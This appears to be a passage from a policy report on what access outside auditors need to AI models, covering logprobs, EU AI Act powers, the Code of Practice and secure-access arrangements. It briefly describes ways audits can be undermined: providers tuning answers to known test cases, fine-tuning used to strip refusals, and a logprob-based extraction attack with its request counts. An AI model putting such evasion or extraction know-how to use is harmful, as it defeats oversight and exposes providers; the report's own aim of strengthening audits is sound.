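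Logprobs give an auditor more information than text alone but less than full access to the model. Suppose the probability that a model answers "yes" to a question is 0.62 when the user claims to be liberal and 0.71 when the user claims to be conservative. "Yes" is the most likely answer in both cases, so an auditor with only text would have to count replies, and would need about 430 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With logprobs, one query of each version is enough to measure the difference, apart from small fluctuations in the API. The result applies only to the question the auditor asked.

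### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur worry more that auditors might examine the wrong thing. The same training data can produce very different models, depending on the settings and the training method, so auditing the data can only suggest how the finished model behaves. The same is true of auditing the training procedure or the architecture. Querying the trained model shows what it does without revealing trade secrets to the auditor, and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur therefore want every auditor to have at least black-box access.

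This is not an argument against logprobs, because they also come from the trained model and can answer questions the auditor chooses. Cen and Alur name log-probabilities as an example of what else auditors often need.

Their definitions can put equivalent safety-classifier scores in different categories. They count the rating that a hiring algorithm gives an applicant as black-box output because the system returns it. By that rule, a score of 0.83 from a moderation API is black-box, while the same score computed from the first token of a guard model is grey-box, even though an auditor would use both in the same way. A provider worried about giving access to a model's internals could return the second score as an ordinary output.

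A provider can change the model after a black-box audit or, as Casper and colleagues point out, adjust its answers to known test cases. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they describe black-box results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. They themselves list protection against manipulation as a subject for future work.

A special research interface may also run a different version of the model than the public product, so its logprobs may not apply to that product. An auditor can check for this by sending the same prompts to both and comparing the replies, for instance with the model equality test described earlier.

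To decide how much access is enough, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Let $f$ be the model and let $g(f)$ measure how far it exceeds a legal limit, so that a compliant model has $g(f) \le 0$. The auditor can start from either presumption:

$$H_0: g(f) \le 0 \quad \text{(compliant until shown otherwise)}$$

$$J_0: g(f) > 0 \quad \text{(non-compliant until shown otherwise)}$$

Suppose the law allows at most one harmful reply per million, and a model produces one per 10,000, a hundred times the limit. The auditor can do only 1,000 runs. If the auditor presumes compliance, one harmful reply is enough to reject that presumption, because a compliant model has at most a 0.1% chance of producing any in 1,000 runs. But this model has only a 9.5% chance of producing any, so it will usually pass. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, no model can pass on 1,000 runs, because clearing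 one would take about three million runs without a harmful reply.

The choice of presumption also changes the provider's incentives. Under the first, it gains nothing by giving the auditor better tools. Under the second, it has a reason to offer probabilities or even weights, if these allow a convincing estimate from fewer runs. Cen and Alur make this point about evidence in general, and it applies especially to rare harms, because estimating their frequency by counting takes so many runs.

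Some audits need only replies. The bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools, for example, compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Auditors can estimate those rates from repeated queries, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for more access. They also give the example of a limit on the worst result over a whole set of inputs. Such a limit is much harder to check from text, because the auditor has to know how likely a harmful reply is for each input, including inputs that produced no harmful replies when tested.

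### What researchers asked for

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They concluded that sampling replies was enough for many evaluations of the time. Of the 15 evaluation papers they reviewed, five used models only through an API, five used models their own organisation had built, two used open models and three used a mixture. Researchers who studied robustness, such as resistance to attacks, used logits and probabilities more.

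A count of published papers probably understates demand, because researchers don't publish the projects they had to abandon. Seven of the interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said access helped determine which projects they pursued. The papers also date from April 2023 or earlier, before reasoning models made the final token's probability harder to interpret. The review is therefore weak evidence about current needs.

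Bucknall and Trager nevertheless recommend that providers build research APIs that show logits, at least to trusted researchers. They point out that perplexity can't be calculated without output probabilities. A PhD student they interviewed, who worked on evaluation methods, complained that getting statistically significant results through an API could be expensive. Logprobs reduce that expense when the answer is a single token.

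In a footnote, they mention that an API could return probabilities for tokens the user names in advance, not only for the generated or most likely ones. This would suit a safety evaluator best, because the evaluator could always get the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", however unlikely those tokens were. They also ask providers to keep old model versions available, which would let an auditor recheck a calibration result after a newer model comes out.

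Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside auditors. The first is black-box access that also includes the model's reasoning, versions without safety training and the ability to switch off safety filters. The second adds log-probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, the responses of safety classifiers and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. The third adds full logits, activations, gradients and more flexible fine-tuning.

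Charnock and colleagues consider the second level clearly within reach for the leading companies. That is easy to believe of logprobs, which OpenAI once sold to ordinary customers, but fine-tuning is far more sensitive. An evaluator could use it to remove a model's refusals, and a leak of the training data and methods could help others do the same. A company that objects to fine-tuning should still be able to offer logprobs, and Charnock and colleagues invite companies to choose individual items from their list.

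Their second level covers the log-probabilities of output tokens, which is enough for a one-word verdict, but its description does not mention scoring text that the evaluator supplies. Most checks for leaked test questions need such scoring, so an agreement to provide only "log-probabilities" could leave an auditor unable to run those checks.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts to do the work. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The text does not mention logits or probabilities. Enforcement, including requests for access, began on 2 August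 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before that date, lists what such a request may include: APIs, source code, model weights, the computers that run the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. The Commission may ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. The list again omits logits and probabilities, but this hardly matters because the Commission can ask for the weights.

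The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission would have to connect its request to a purpose. This should be easy for logprobs. For example, the Commission would want the scores from a provider's filter to find out whether the filter misses too many dangerous requests at the chosen threshold.

Two further provisions address problems evaluators have with public APIs. Providers must not impose technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum speeds and volumes. A cap of a few scored requests a day would presumably violate the ban on such constraints. The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logging that could record the Commission's access, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions.

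Only the Commission and the experts it appoints have these powers, so a university laboratory or non-profit evaluator can't use them to demand anything. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. Organisations that test models for companies before release have the most relevant experience, but those contracts may make it harder for them to qualify.

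### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice is more relevant to those organisations. Providers can choose to follow it as one way of complying with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risks. Signatories are exempt if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

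The Code comes closer than Article 92 to guaranteeing access to probabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the Code as listing logits among its examples of adequate access, along with activations, gradients, reasoning traces and the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. But listing logits as an example doesn't require companies to provide them in every evaluation, and Charnock and colleagues find it unclear what the "appropriate" access required by the Code means in practice.

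The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as whatever providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. This definition is partly circular, because if every major provider stopped giving evaluators logprobs, a company could argue that best practice no longer included sharing them.

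Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these three standards, placing logprobs under the state of the art and full logits, activations and gradients beyond it. They reason that no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. However, if the Code gives activations and gradients as examples of adequate access, a company can't easily dismiss them as exotic. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation and warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

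The Code's standard for scientific rigour gives evaluators a better argument for access to probabilities. According to the glossary, evaluators can show that their results are valid by using large enough samples, measuring statistical power and keeping test data out of training. An evaluator could ask for logprobs to get enough precision from a short test, and for the scoring of supplied text to check whether the questions had leaked into the training data.

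### The access evaluators have had

Judging by published evaluations, outside evaluators have mostly worked from text. Charnock and colleagues surveyed the public record up to January 2026 and found that evaluators could often only query a model and read its replies, sometimes with its reasoning.

METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI systems, obtained reasoning traces in one evaluation. OpenAI also stated that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which gave METR some reassurance but no data for calculations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

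UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received much more when they tested safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of the safety classifiers, details of the safeguards' design, lists of known vulnerabilities, and classifier scores, which could in principle show how close an attack came to the threshold. The companies were evidently willing to share graded outputs to help find weaknesses in the classifiers.

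Charnock and colleagues cite only one precedent for providing token log-probabilities, which OpenAI did in 2023. The public record is incomplete, as they acknowledge, and some evaluators may have had access that nobody reported.

The lack of probabilities matters more when auditors have little time to test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company unable to offer more time could partly compensate by providing logprobs, because evaluators would need fewer samples. Miller calculated such a reduction for questions with one-token answers. Logprobs would help much less in tests where an agent works on a task for hours, and many tests for dangerous capabilities take that form.

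In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Working inside the company could save an evaluator much negotiation, but it doesn't guarantee access to logprobs. The terms would have to grant that access and specify which model versions the evaluator can query, whether they can score their own text, and whether they may publish the results.

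### Controlled access and the providers' objections

According to Charnock and colleagues, providers object to wider access mainly because evaluators might leak secrets or misuse the model, and because arranging the access takes up staff time. One leak they mention is the extraction attack of Carlini and colleagues, which used logprobs to find a model's hidden width.

For most of the measurements in this report, an interface could prevent that attack by returning the probabilities of only a few fixed tokens. The attack counts independent directions in a table with one column per token, so with $k$ tokens

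$$\text{number of directions found} \le k$$

however many prompts the evaluator sends. An interface that returns only "safe" and "unsafe" can reveal at most two directions, whether the hidden width is 2,048 or 20,000. The provider has to fix the list for the whole project. If evaluators could name new tokens with every request, they could put the full table together piece by piece.

Scoring supplied text is harder to restrict this way, because the evaluator can supply any token. But each request reveals the probability of only one next token after a given beginning. For a model with a hidden width of 4,096, the same attack would need more than 4,096 different next tokens after each of more than 4,096 beginnings, or about 17 million requests. Oren and colleagues' test for a leaked benchmark would need about 2,600 requests. A per-project quota could therefore allow the test while stopping the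 attack and large-scale copying.

Access to activations or gradients needs stronger protection. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor develops the test on a mock model and mock data, and the provider then runs the auditor's code on the real model and returns the results. For tests based on logprobs, almost any open-weight model could serve as the mock. The provider could return only an average precision or a calibration error, so no individual logits would leave its servers.

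Such a short answer can hide mistakes. If the code looks for "unsafe" but the model writes "Unsafe", the average precision may be meaningless, and the auditor could not tell. The code should also report how much probability the model gave to the expected tokens. An auditor would usually want the score of each test item too, to find out which kinds of harmful request the classifier missed.

Running the code on the provider's premises also creates a risk for the auditor, because the provider might see the test questions and train its next model on them. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails of what an evaluator did, which protect the provider. To protect the test, the EU regulation lets the Commission have logging switched off. A log of session times and the amount of data exported could serve both purposes if it didn't record the prompts. Secure enclaves, which isolate a computation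 inside protected hardware, could keep both the model and the test secret, but they require all parties to be online at the same time.

The third option is to bring the auditor to a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. They also note that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. A secure room makes sense for work with weights, but would be an expensive way to get two probabilities per prompt.

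| Arrangement | Protection of the model | Work for the provider | Secrecy of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research API with fixed tokens and a quota | Good for probabilities | Low once built | Depends on logging |
| Auditor's code run by the provider | Good, if only summaries leave | Reviewing and running each test | Poor without an enclave or similar protection |
| Auditor in a secure room | Depends on supervision and contracts | High | Good, if the auditor controls the session |

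None of these arrangements removes the staff costs. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison at each company and common standards, so that the two sides don't negotiate every evaluation from the beginning. Those standards are at an early stage. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, brought together around 40 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups and policy institutions. Its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that there was still no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* proposes a matrix that sets types of access against their risks. Such a matrix would be most useful here if it listed logprobs separately from fine-tuning and activations.

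Security measures also don't address a provider's wish to avoid an unfavourable result. Casper and colleagues expect companies to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. Bucknall and Trager propose that a board independent of the company's own research decide which outside projects receive access, and they raise the possibility of a separate intermediary body. Someone would still have to choose the board, but either arrangement would make it harder for a company to turn away critics.

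Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had in every audit, which takes almost no effort. For probabilities, the disclosure should state which tokens the interface returned them for, whether the auditors could score their own text, and whether reasoning was switched on. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator looked for a leaked benchmark and found none, or had no means of looking.
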